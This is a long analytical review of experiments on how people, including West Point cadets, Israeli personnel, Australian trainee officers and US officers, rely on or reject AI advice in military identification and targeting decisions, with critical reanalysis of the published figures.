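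The experiment did not measure how often people accepted wrong advice, so it doesn't directly contradict the aircraft result. But it does cast doubt on the idea that technical knowledge gives people good judgement about when to rely on AI. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems. Much of Horowitz and Kahn's index is technical in the same way, including its quiz and the credit it gives for programming.

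Practical instruction may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop changed how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. The students' ratings of their own AI skills hardly changed and didn't predict how they used the model or how well they did. An index based partly on self-reported exposure to AI could therefore miss people's skill in managing their use of it.

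That skill includes recognising when there isn't enough information to answer. In the aircraft task, participants had to choose "friendly" or "hostile" even when a decisive feature was hidden. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could withhold judgement did so less often after AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. The researchers do not yet know whether teaching people how AI fails would reverse this. They also deliberately used an AI that was almost always wrong, and have not tested the effect with a mostly reliable one.

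### Familiarity, trust and support for weapons

Studies of attitudes find that familiarity often makes people more favourable to AI, though military uses are a significant exception. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn, Macdonald and Schneider, 2023) examined surveys of American adults from 2018 and 2020 that covered autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People with familiarity and expertise in AI were more likely than others to support every application except weapons. Opposition to military uses grew slightly between the two surveys.

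This is evidence that willingness to rely on AI is not one general attitude that rises and falls with knowledge. Someone may support AI surgeons but oppose AI weapons. The evidence has little bearing on the aircraft curve, because supporting a technology is different from changing an answer on its advice.

More recent findings don't show trust falling at higher levels of use. Edelman, a public relations firm, polled people in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in autumn 2025 and reported that those who use AI more also trust it more. The firm describes experience as the fastest route to trust, but a poll can't rule out that people who already trust AI choose to use it more. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities put in more.

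*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) points to a likely reason. Fluent, instant answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, and novices are especially vulnerable. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's view of beginners. But the review also links heavy use to poorer monitoring of one's own thinking, so experience without reflection might increase reliance where Horowitz and Kahn expect it to fall.

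### What counts as moderate familiarity now?

The nine-country survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues argue that its results are still comparable with recent ones, because the aircraft task does not depend on technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They are probably right about the task, but scores on the index are harder to compare. People now hear about AI constantly and are more likely to recognise that an everyday application uses it, and both raise their scores. Someone could score much higher without learning anything about where AI fails.

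The effect of greater exposure to AI on reliance depends on which version of the curve is correct. In the fitted model, the average person in 2022 was well below the peak, so greater exposure would move many people towards it and increase switching. In the simple plot, the average person was already at the peak, so greater exposure would move people past it and reduce switching. If the peak depends on how someone compares with others of the same period, it could move with the average. The 2022 data aren't enough to tell which of these possibilities is correct.

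West Point cadets tested in 2025 provide a limited check. Their average background score was 0.41 on a revised index that weights knowledge, familiarity and experience equally. Applying the 2022 weights to their average scores gives about 0.39, which is also close to the fitted peak of 0.42. Based on background alone, they should have been among the people most inclined to switch. They switched less than civilians of similar age and education, but they were also much better at identifying aircraft, which gave them more reason to keep their first answers.

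## Are West Point cadets less prone than civilians to follow wrong advice?

West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians in the aircraft task. When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for civilians of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may account for the difference. The evidence that cadets made fewer of these errors is fairly good, but the evidence about why is much weaker, because the two groups differed in many other ways and military training was not randomly assigned.

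### Opposite predictions

Before the experiment there were reasonable arguments on both sides. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons why officers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians:

- Armies want to decide faster, which could lead officers to hand decisions to a system even when they know it makes mistakes.
- Officers who are well aware of their own limits in a fast battle may lean on a machine that promises greater accuracy, and overlook signs that it has limits too.
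- The average officer may not have enough technical training to understand how AI fails.

Cadets might instead be less prone than civilians to follow wrong advice, because West Point teaches all of them about military technology and its responsible use, including those who study English or political science. The academy also has an AI curriculum, and it made the relationship between humans and machines on the battlefield its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Cadets have a strong incentive to learn to use such systems well, because they become second lieutenants when they graduate and can expect to use them in combat.

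The researchers made only one prediction about algorithm aversion, which was that cadets would reject good advice less often than civilians. Cadets who trusted AI too much would not reject its advice, and cadets who trusted it appropriately would use it as intended.

### Who took part

The researchers recruited cadets in May 2025 through an introductory international relations course that every cadet has to take. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total for completing the survey, which 236 (45%) did. The invited cadets were therefore a good cross-section, but those who responded were volunteers.

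The comparison group was the 702 civilians in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The revised AI background index, recalculated for both groups, also counts a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Average age** | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| **Women** | 28% | 57% |
| **STEM education** | 59% | 36% |
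| **AI background index** | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| **AI knowledge score** | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **Practice aircraft identified correctly** | 77% | 52% |
| **Trust in AI (0 to 1)** | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The cadets and civilians are similar in age but differ in almost every other respect. Most importantly, the civilians did little better than guessing in the practice rounds, while most cadets could do the task.

Cadets and civilians had nearly the same overall trust in AI, but they differed on specific statements about it. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the share who agree with a statement minus the share who disagree. Cadets were more worried that AI is dangerous (+36, against +16 for civilians) but much less likely to find it sinister (−33 against +7). On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans (−7), while civilians agreed (+27).

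Cadets were also more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits (88 versus 73) and more likely to find AI exciting (80 versus 62). The two civilian figures nearly match the share of the whole 2022 sample that agreed with each statement, so they may not be net figures.

### How often each group followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared the groups' mistakes rather than their switches by counting how often each group followed wrong advice (automation bias) and how often it rejected right advice (algorithm aversion). They included only AI advice from the easier rounds.

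| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Automation bias** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Algorithm aversion** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The difference between cadets and civilians is statistically significant for automation bias but not for algorithm aversion. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone than civilians to automation bias but just as reluctant to accept good advice.

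These percentages need careful reading, because they are not shares of the occasions on which someone could have made the error. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The totals are too large for that. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine advice conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of trials with AI advice is:

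- Cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524
- Civilians: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

The AI's advice was right at random half of the time, so it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants were. That would be about 260 trials for cadets and 780 for civilians. The reported totals, 516 and 1,592, are about twice as large, so they seem to include trials in which the AI and the participant agreed.

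If the advice was wrong in half of the trials, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 such trials (7.8%), and civilians did so in 143 of about 796 (18.0%).

A regression in the same study gives nearly the same result. It covers only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. The predicted rates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). These figures are better to quote than 3.9% and 9.0%, although the ratio between the groups is similar.

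### Did cadets reject good advice as often as civilians?

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to defend, because the published count appears to include cases in which cadets rejected no advice. For example, a cadet might correctly identify an aircraft as hostile, see that the AI agrees, and keep the answer. The AI contradicted cadets in only about 260 trials. For 229 of those to be rejections of right advice, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong nearly every time, yet they got 77% right in practice.

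We can make a rough correction. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials and they failed to switch in 229, they switched to the right answer about 29 times. The same subtraction gives about 78 for civilians. To turn these counts into rates, we also need to know how often each group's first answer was right in the easier rounds. The table shows the results if people did as well as they had in practice, and if both groups got 65% of their first answers right.

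| Estimated rate when the AI contradicts the first answer | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| ***First answers as accurate as in practice (77% and 52%)*** | | |
| **Follow wrong advice** | 10% | 35% |
| **Reject right advice** | 51% | 80% |
| ***First answers 65% accurate in both groups*** | | |
| **Follow wrong advice** | 12% | 28% |
| **Reject right advice** | 68% | 72% |

Under both assumptions, cadets follow wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The result for right advice depends on the assumption, and cadets might be far more willing than civilians to accept a correction or hardly more willing at all.

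Neither assumption is clearly right. The first implies that civilians followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which would be strange for people who could barely tell the aircraft apart. The civilians may have improved with practice. The estimates for right advice also depend on small numbers. If the AI was right in ten more of the cadets' trials than expected, which could easily happen by chance, their 29 useful switches would become 39.

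The published claim that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm is therefore unreliable. The related finding that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice is also unreliable, at least at the reported size, because agreement with the AI inflates one side of the comparison. Kahn and colleagues infer from this finding that whatever protects cadets against automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. The data may fit that inference, but they may also fit cadets being better at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice.

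### How strong is the evidence for the gap?

The result depends on 20 cases in which cadets followed wrong advice. If they had followed it as often as civilians, there would have been about 46. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be very large or fairly small. In the regression, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a comparable civilian, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.19 to 0.81.

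Kahn and colleagues report two significance tests for the gap. The simple comparison of 3.9% with 9.0% gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats every trial as independent, although the same person contributed several. The regression accounts for this and gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is still good evidence of a difference, but weaker than the first p-value suggests.

The experiment provides little information about individual cadets. Wrong AI advice appeared in two of the nine conditions, so the average cadet received it about once in the five easier rounds, and more than a quarter of cadets would never have received it. A cadet who made no errors may have been careful or may never have received wrong advice.

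### How well tested the adviser was

Kahn and colleagues also looked at what made each group change its answers, whether or not the change was correct. Here the study contains an unexplained discrepancy. Its summary tables give switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, about half as much. Both pairs show cadets switching roughly two fifths less often than civilians, so the comparison holds up better than the levels do. The breakdown by type of adviser uses the lower figures:

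| Switching rate | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| **Human analyst** | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| **Extensively tested and trained** | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| **Still in testing and training** | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but this information made almost no difference for civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human had no significant effect in either group.

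The cadets gave more weight to advisers described as well tested, and the researchers see this as a sign of "justified confidence", West Point's term for trust that matches a system's real accuracy. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, and the cadets apparently read the description and used it. But in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is useful only to the extent that it is true. An exaggerated account of a system's trials would easily mislead someone with the same habit.

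Kahn and colleagues report how often participants followed wrong advice from the AI but not from the human analyst, so we can't tell whether cadets resist bad advice from machines in particular or bad advice in general. The second seems more likely, because cadets switched answers about half as often as civilians whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Cadets may have been less willing to change their answers regardless of the advice.

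### Does military education explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove that training made the difference and that the causal mechanism is beyond the scope of their study. But they go further in their conclusion and suggest that education and training can reduce some of the biases that come with AI decision-support systems.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* went further still, presenting the benefit of training as the study's finding. Horowitz was more cautious in the same article, saying that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the US military today.

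The study compared West Point cadets in 2025 with young people from nine countries in 2022, and several differences between the two groups could have produced the gap. It did not test the effect of training, because it had no group of cadets without the AI curriculum and did not measure the cadets before they took it.

The cadets had higher AI background scores, which the researchers treat as early support for their hypothesis, but these scores don't explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. AI background had no detectable effect in the regression, and adjusting for it and the other measured characteristics barely changed the gap. The rates were 7.8% for cadets and 18.0% for civilians before adjustment, and 8.3% and 18.2% after. The score could have missed the relevant kind of knowledge, such as practice in questioning a system's output.

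The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. Cadets who could tell the aircraft apart had a reason to keep a correct answer, while civilians who were guessing would do no worse on average by following the adviser. The easier rounds were meant to let people check the advice, but they only help people who can use the guide.

The regression adjusts for practice scores, which had no significant effect. That isn't strong evidence against this explanation, because the scores are a noisy measure of skill. Each is based on only five aircraft, and most of the variation among civilians was probably luck, as in the full 2022 sample. Adjusting for them therefore can't remove the whole effect of skill.

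Skilled people also have more opportunities to make this error, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer is right. The cadets made fewer errors despite this, which is some evidence that they are less prone to follow wrong advice.

The civilians were surveyed three years before the cadets, which might explain some of the difference in their results. Kahn and colleagues argue that civilians tested in 2025 would have behaved much the same, because the task has not changed and the average person, especially outside the United States, may still know little about AI. They add that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the age of the civilian data does not affect.

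Both groups did the same task, but how civilians would have behaved in 2025 is a guess that relies on the disputed curve from the 2022 survey. That guess is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that some of the cadets' higher AI scores undoubtedly reflect greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. The argument about training assumes what the comparison is meant to show. If young people everywhere had become warier of AI by 2025, for example because chatbots had given them wrong answers, cadets would look better than the 2022 civilians even if West Point had taught them nothing.

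The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one American institution, and the regression does not control for country. If the nine countries contributed equally to the civilian group, only about 80 of the 702 civilians were in the United States. Comparing the cadets with only the American civilians would remove the difference in nationality, but the result would be imprecise with so few people.

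The setting may have encouraged cadets to answer carefully, since the director of their own course sent the survey and it concerned a skill their profession values. They earned bonus points just for finishing, so the points gave them no direct incentive to be accurate. The 55% who did not complete the survey may also have been the less conscientious cadets.

Carelessness among civilians could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Someone clicking at random would start with the right answer half the time and switch away from it in half of those cases, so they would appear to follow wrong advice 25% of the time. Nearly 60% of civilians would have had to click at random for that alone to raise the rate from the cadets' 8% to the civilians' 18%. But random clickers would change half of their answers, and civilians changed at most 23% of theirs, so no more than 46% of civilians can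 have been clicking at random, even if nobody else ever switched.

The cadets may have been harder to mislead even before their first class on AI. West Point selects its students, who have also chosen a military career, and people who do well in that process may be more attentive, self-assured or resistant to pressure than other students their age. The regression adjusts for sex and age but not for these traits.

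Military education remains a plausible explanation, and its effect could come from something other than knowledge of AI. Cadets practise making decisions under pressure and answering for them, and the AI background index does not measure this experience. Testing new cadets on arrival and again after the AI curriculum would help to separate the effect of training from that of selection, if a similar group took both tests without the curriculum in between.

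## Do people approve lethal force more readily when a machine recommends it?

In the largest experiment with military personnel, Israeli participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from an AI than when it came from human intelligence officers. By contrast, American civilians in a simulated drone task usually deferred to an AI that disagreed with them, although its advice was random. Australian cadets made about as many correct decisions to shoot or hold fire with AI labels on the screen as without them.

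These three sets of experiments come closer to an officer's decision than the aircraft task did, because participants in that task never had to fire on anything. But the experiments measure different things, and only the American and Australian researchers report how people responded to advice they knew to be wrong.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targeting recommendations, and press reports of very rapid approvals in Gaza seem to support this assumption. *Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested it. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. They then ran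 two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times the number of cadets in the West Point study.

A University of Haifa project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, outlines a survey experiment in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers thought personnel might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limitations and about who would answer for its mistakes.

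*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

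The abstract says only that "explainable AI" features, which show users what a recommendation is based on, reduced aversion to the algorithm, not that they eliminated it. Both descriptions could be accurate if the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay give the direction of these differences but not their size.

The law of armed conflict may explain why the gap is larger when collateral damage is high. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and an officer who doubts that a target is genuine has less advantage to weigh against that harm. This explanation is simpler than supposing that people trust machines less as the stakes rise.

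Suppose an officer values destroying a target at 100, and believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. The expected advantage is 90 for a target identified by the analysts and 80 for one identified by the AI. If the officer puts the harm to civilians at 20, both strikes look acceptable. If the harm is 85, only the strike on the analysts' target does. Real judgements about proportionality are not calculated this way, but the example shows how a constant, modest distrust of the AI could affect only the most harmful strikes.

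### What a lower approval rate can show

The Israeli experiments measured a source effect, which is a difference in how people respond to information depending on where they believe it came from. The result is good evidence that military personnel don't approve a strike more readily just because a machine proposed it. We can't tell from this result whether they would notice if the machine proposed the wrong target.

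Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 nominations from human analysts and 60 of 100 from an AI, and 20 of the AI's nominations are wrong. The source effect is ten percentage points whether or not the officers can tell which nominations are wrong. If they reject all 20, they prevent every mistaken strike the AI recommended. If they reject nominations without regard to quality, they approve about 12 of the wrong ones.

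Researchers could separate these cases only by including nominations they knew to be wrong. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any such nominations, and both describe participants' willingness to approve strikes rather than the accuracy of their decisions. The lack of evidence for automation bias therefore means only that personnel did not favour the machine over human officers.

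The term "algorithm aversion" also implies that personnel should have followed the AI's advice, which a source effect alone cannot establish. If the AI and the human officers supplied equally good information, personnel were inconsistent, but they may have erred by approving too many strikes based on human intelligence rather than too few based on the AI's. If they had good reason to think the AI was less accurate, they were right to be more cautious about its advice.

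The effect of more detailed information is just as hard to judge. Detail might help an officer tell sound nominations from bad ones, or it might make all nominations more convincing, including the bad ones. According to the abstract, the explanation features promoted more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging, but people can think carefully about a misleading explanation and still accept it. The gap could also have closed because participants approved more strikes based on the AI's information or fewer based on human information, and these would have very different consequences.

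Officers could approve a much smaller share of targets and still authorise more strikes if AI gave them many more targets to consider. In an illustration by Shereshevsky, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Officers who approved only one in a hundred of the AI's targets would authorise about 180 strikes, more than if they had approved every target the analysts found. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that such an increase could erode restraint in war even if every strike were lawful. Their argument is theoretical and is not based on the experiments.

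### Civilians and a robot that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, looked at what people do when the machine is wrong. In two experiments, participants flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations and decided at each one whether to fire a missile:

1. Eight aerial photographs of buildings flashed by, each for 0.65 seconds. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies.
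2. One photograph reappeared without its symbol. The participant identified the people there as enemies or allies and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
3. A robot gave its own identification. It disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, regardless of who was right.
4. The participant made a second identification and rated their confidence again.
5. The robot repeated its agreement or disagreement, and the participant fired or withdrew.

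To encourage participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The robot said when introducing itself that it could make mistakes, and it told participants that the final decision was theirs. Participants never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

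| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 undergraduates | 423 American adults online |
| **First identification correct** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Kept identification when the robot agreed** | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| **Reversed identification when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Reversed decision about force when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| **Final identification correct when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

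A reversed decision about force means firing on people first identified as allies, or withdrawing from people first identified as enemies.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-size humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. In the second, participants reversed their identification 68% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed, 69% when a talking machine did, and 65% when a machine disagreed through a text box. Military software usually looks much more like the text box than the humanoid, so the finding suggests that such software could also be persuasive.

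As in the aircraft survey, the reversals include both corrections and new mistakes, and the first experiment's accuracy figures make it possible to separate them. In 100 trials with disagreement, participants would start with about 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones. They would reverse 58 and end up with 18 fewer right answers, so about 38 reversals abandoned a right answer and 20 corrected a mistake. They had some sense of when to give way, since they followed the robot's advice just over 70% of the time when it was right, but they also followed it about 53% of the time when it was wrong.

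The second experiment's figures are harder to reconcile. The same calculation suggests participants followed wrong advice 70% of the time and right advice only 62% of the time. But in the study's regression, participants were less likely to reverse a right answer than a wrong one, which means they were less likely to follow wrong advice. If that regression and the overall reversal rate are correct, participants followed wrong advice about 62% of the time, and their accuracy after disagreement fell to roughly 52%, not 41.3%. The robot made them less accurate either way, but it is uncertain by how much.

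### Were the civilians biased?

The robot's advice was random, so any reliance on it was excessive, though it is less clear that participants should have known this. Once the symbol had disappeared, they could check the advice only against their memory, and their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. In both experiments, participants who changed their answer after the robot disagreed had an initial confidence of about 50, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept theirs.

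In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given those beliefs, deferring to the robot was sensible. Their mistake was assuming it was good at the task without any evidence of its performance.

Twelve trials gave participants little basis for concluding that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might reasonably have inferred it from the frequent disagreements. The random robot disagreed with them six times, but a robot that was right 90% of the time would still disagree about four times in twelve with a person who was right 72% of the time. Nobody told participants who was wrong. The experiment is therefore a less clear case of bias than one in which people can check the advice, though officers also often have to decide before anyone knows the truth.

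The robot also affected people who didn't change their answers. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by an average of 16 points, although its agreement carried no information. This effect, which a switching rate doesn't measure, could make an officer more certain of a wrong target.

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their experiments can't show whether participants deferred to the robot because it was a machine. The Israeli study compared human and machine advisers but, unlike these experiments, did not report how people handled errors.

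Participants were more likely to abandon an initial identification of enemies than one of allies, so the robot's influence was not mainly towards killing. In the study's regressions, the odds of reversing a decision about force were 2.1 times as high after an initial identification of enemies as after one of allies in the first experiment, and 2.3 times as high in the second. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less susceptible to bad AI advice to cause harm than to bad advice to refrain from it. The difference could also reflect a general reluctance to fire, because the reported models do not test whether it depends on the robot's disagreement.

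### Australian cadets and AI image labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested a less intrusive form of advice in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. They used labels that imitate software that detects and names objects in a video feed. Their 81 participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy who had completed at least their first year.

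Each participant played a gunner who used a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could click a mouse to shoot the person who appeared. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one setting, the person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other, the person walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had correct labels, wrong labels or none.

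The labels made no detectable difference to the first 54 participants. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 other cadets.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct labels** | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| **No labels** | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| **Wrong labels** | 75.9% | 72.2% |
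| **All clips** | 77.6% | 69.4% |

The researchers say the figures for each type of label come from the cabin clips alone, but the figures average out to the rate for all clips, so they seem to cover both settings. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between labels in their models. With blurred footage, participants did best when the labels were wrong, probably by chance.

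The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. There were about 216 decisions for each type of label in the first round, which used clear footage, and 108 in the second, which used blurred footage. If we treat each decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of correct over wrong labels runs from about −5 to +11 percentage points with clear footage and from −15 to +10 with blurred footage. The blurred round had only half as many participants, even though blurring was supposed to make the labels more useful.

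Blurring the clips may not have created the doubt the researchers wanted. Participants who saw the blurred clips were less accurate than those who saw the clear ones but more confident that they had decided correctly. The two groups also differed in experience, with second-year students making up 44% of the second group and none of the first.

The cadets had good reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in a shorter article on the same experiments, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, that the briefing warned participants that labels could be wrong. Many participants reported that they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. Wrong labels were about as common as correct ones, so their distrust was sensible rather than a case of algorithm aversion. The researchers recommend that future experiments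 use an AI that is right 80% of the time.

Many cadets nevertheless believed that the labels had affected them. With blurred footage, 38% said that correct labels had helped them and 45% said that wrong ones had hurt. But 22% thought that wrong labels had helped, probably because the labels matched their own misreading of the scene. Their decisions showed no clear effect of either kind, so people's own accounts of how much an AI influences them may be unreliable.

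### When cadets shot people without weapons

The cadets' most serious errors involved the camera, which had an unusual shape. For a person in military clothing with wrong labels, the researchers' model predicts that cadets viewing clear footage decided correctly 94% of the time when the person held a rifle and 32% when they held the camera. With blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. The correct decision was to spare anyone with a camera, so these predictions imply that cadets shot the person holding it about two thirds of the time with clear footage and four fifths with blurred footage.

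Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the experiment found no reliable benefit. The statistical models estimate a single effect of labels across weapons and harmless objects, so they could have missed a benefit limited to the camera clips.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that, with clear footage, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. The person had a weapon in half of the scenarios, so those percentages imply an overall accuracy of 82.5%, which doesn't match the 77.6% in the rest of the data.

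The figures are consistent if 96.1% of participants' decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, participants were too quick to shoot, firing in about two thirds of the clips and shooting roughly 42% of the unarmed people.

The researchers report only how the AI labels affected correct decisions. If the labels made cadets more willing to fire, the cadets would shoot more armed people and more unarmed people, and the share of correct decisions might hardly change. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether AI labels make people more willing to use force.

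### Why the results differ

| | *Black Box Warfare* | Holbrook and colleagues | Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | 558 American students and other adults | 81 Australian trainee officers |
| **Order of judgement and advice** | Intelligence first, then a decision | Own judgement, advice, then a final decision | Labels on screen during a single decision |
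| **Feedback on accuracy** | None mentioned | None | None, but wrong labels were often visible |
| **Main outcome** | Willingness to approve a strike | Reversed judgements and decisions about force | Share of correct decisions |
| **Comparison with human advice** | Yes | No | No |
| **Advice the researchers knew to be wrong** | None mentioned | Yes | Yes |

The American and Australian results can be compared by how accurate people were after right and wrong advice. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, the reported figures imply that final identifications were correct about 91% of the time when the robot was right and 34% when it was wrong, a difference of 57 percentage points. In the Australian experiment, the difference was less than three points when the footage was clear, and the gap between the two experiments is too large to be explained by chance.

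Military training might explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed in how much people could see for themselves. The Australians could watch the person and the object for many seconds, and most felt sure of their decisions, while the Americans had to remember a symbol they saw for less than a second. Americans who were less confident at the start were more likely to give way, which fits this explanation. We would need to give soldiers and civilians the same task to find out how much training matters.

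The form of the advice may also have mattered. A cadet could ignore a label, but the robot openly disagreed with participants, asked them to choose again and repeated its objection if they did not change their answer. That puts more social pressure on a person than most software does, although the text-box version applied less pressure and had almost the same effect.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might rely less on bad advice if they had to deliberate before seeing it. But their participants chose an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot responded, and still reversed most of the answers it disputed. Asking an officer to make an independent judgement first may therefore offer little protection if the officer cannot check that judgement afterwards.

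## What makes senior officers say they trust military AI?

Senior US officers say they trust a military AI system more when it kills few civilians, makes few errors, leaves people some control and is subject to regulation. Civilian deaths have by far the largest effect. The officers never received a wrong recommendation, so their answers don't show whether they would catch one.

The main evidence comes from Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many of the US military's future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) gives the full results. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), an earlier article on the same experiment, reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample and do not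 represent the US military as a whole.

### How the conjoint experiment worked

A conjoint experiment varies many features of a described option at once and estimates the effect of each. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that US Army forces adopt in a large war against a peer adversary, and after each one rated the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25 on the new one.

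The table lists the nine features and an invented pair of profiles.

| Feature | Versions | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform** | Ground, air or space | Air | Air |
| **Purpose** | Strikes, or non-lethal tasks such as intelligence collection | Intelligence | Strikes |
| **Precision** | Moderate, substantial or maximum | Maximum | Moderate |
| **Autonomy** | Manual, mixed or full | Mixed | Full |
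| **Civilian deaths** | Ranges from 0–2 upwards | 20–22 | 20–22 |
| **Soldiers saved** | Ranges from 0–2 upwards | 20–22 | 20–22 |
| **Contribution to the mission** | Low, medium or high | Medium | Medium |
| **Regulation** | None, US or international | International | None |
| **Other country using it** | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | France | France |

Suppose an officer gives profile A a 4 and profile B a 2. The profiles differ in four features, so this pair alone can't show which features lowered B's rating.

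Software randomised each feature independently, so fully autonomous systems were about as likely as mixed ones to be precise, lethal or regulated. Over hundreds of ratings, differences in those other features roughly cancel out. Officers gave fully autonomous systems an average rating of 0.59 and mixed systems 0.68, so the estimated effect of full autonomy is −0.09.

### What raised and lowered trust

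| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| **Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2** | −0.31 |
| **Maximum instead of moderate precision** | +0.11 |
| **Full instead of mixed autonomy** | −0.09 |
| **International regulation instead of none** | +0.09 |
| **Intelligence collection instead of strikes** | +0.07 |
| **High instead of medium contribution to the mission** | +0.05 |

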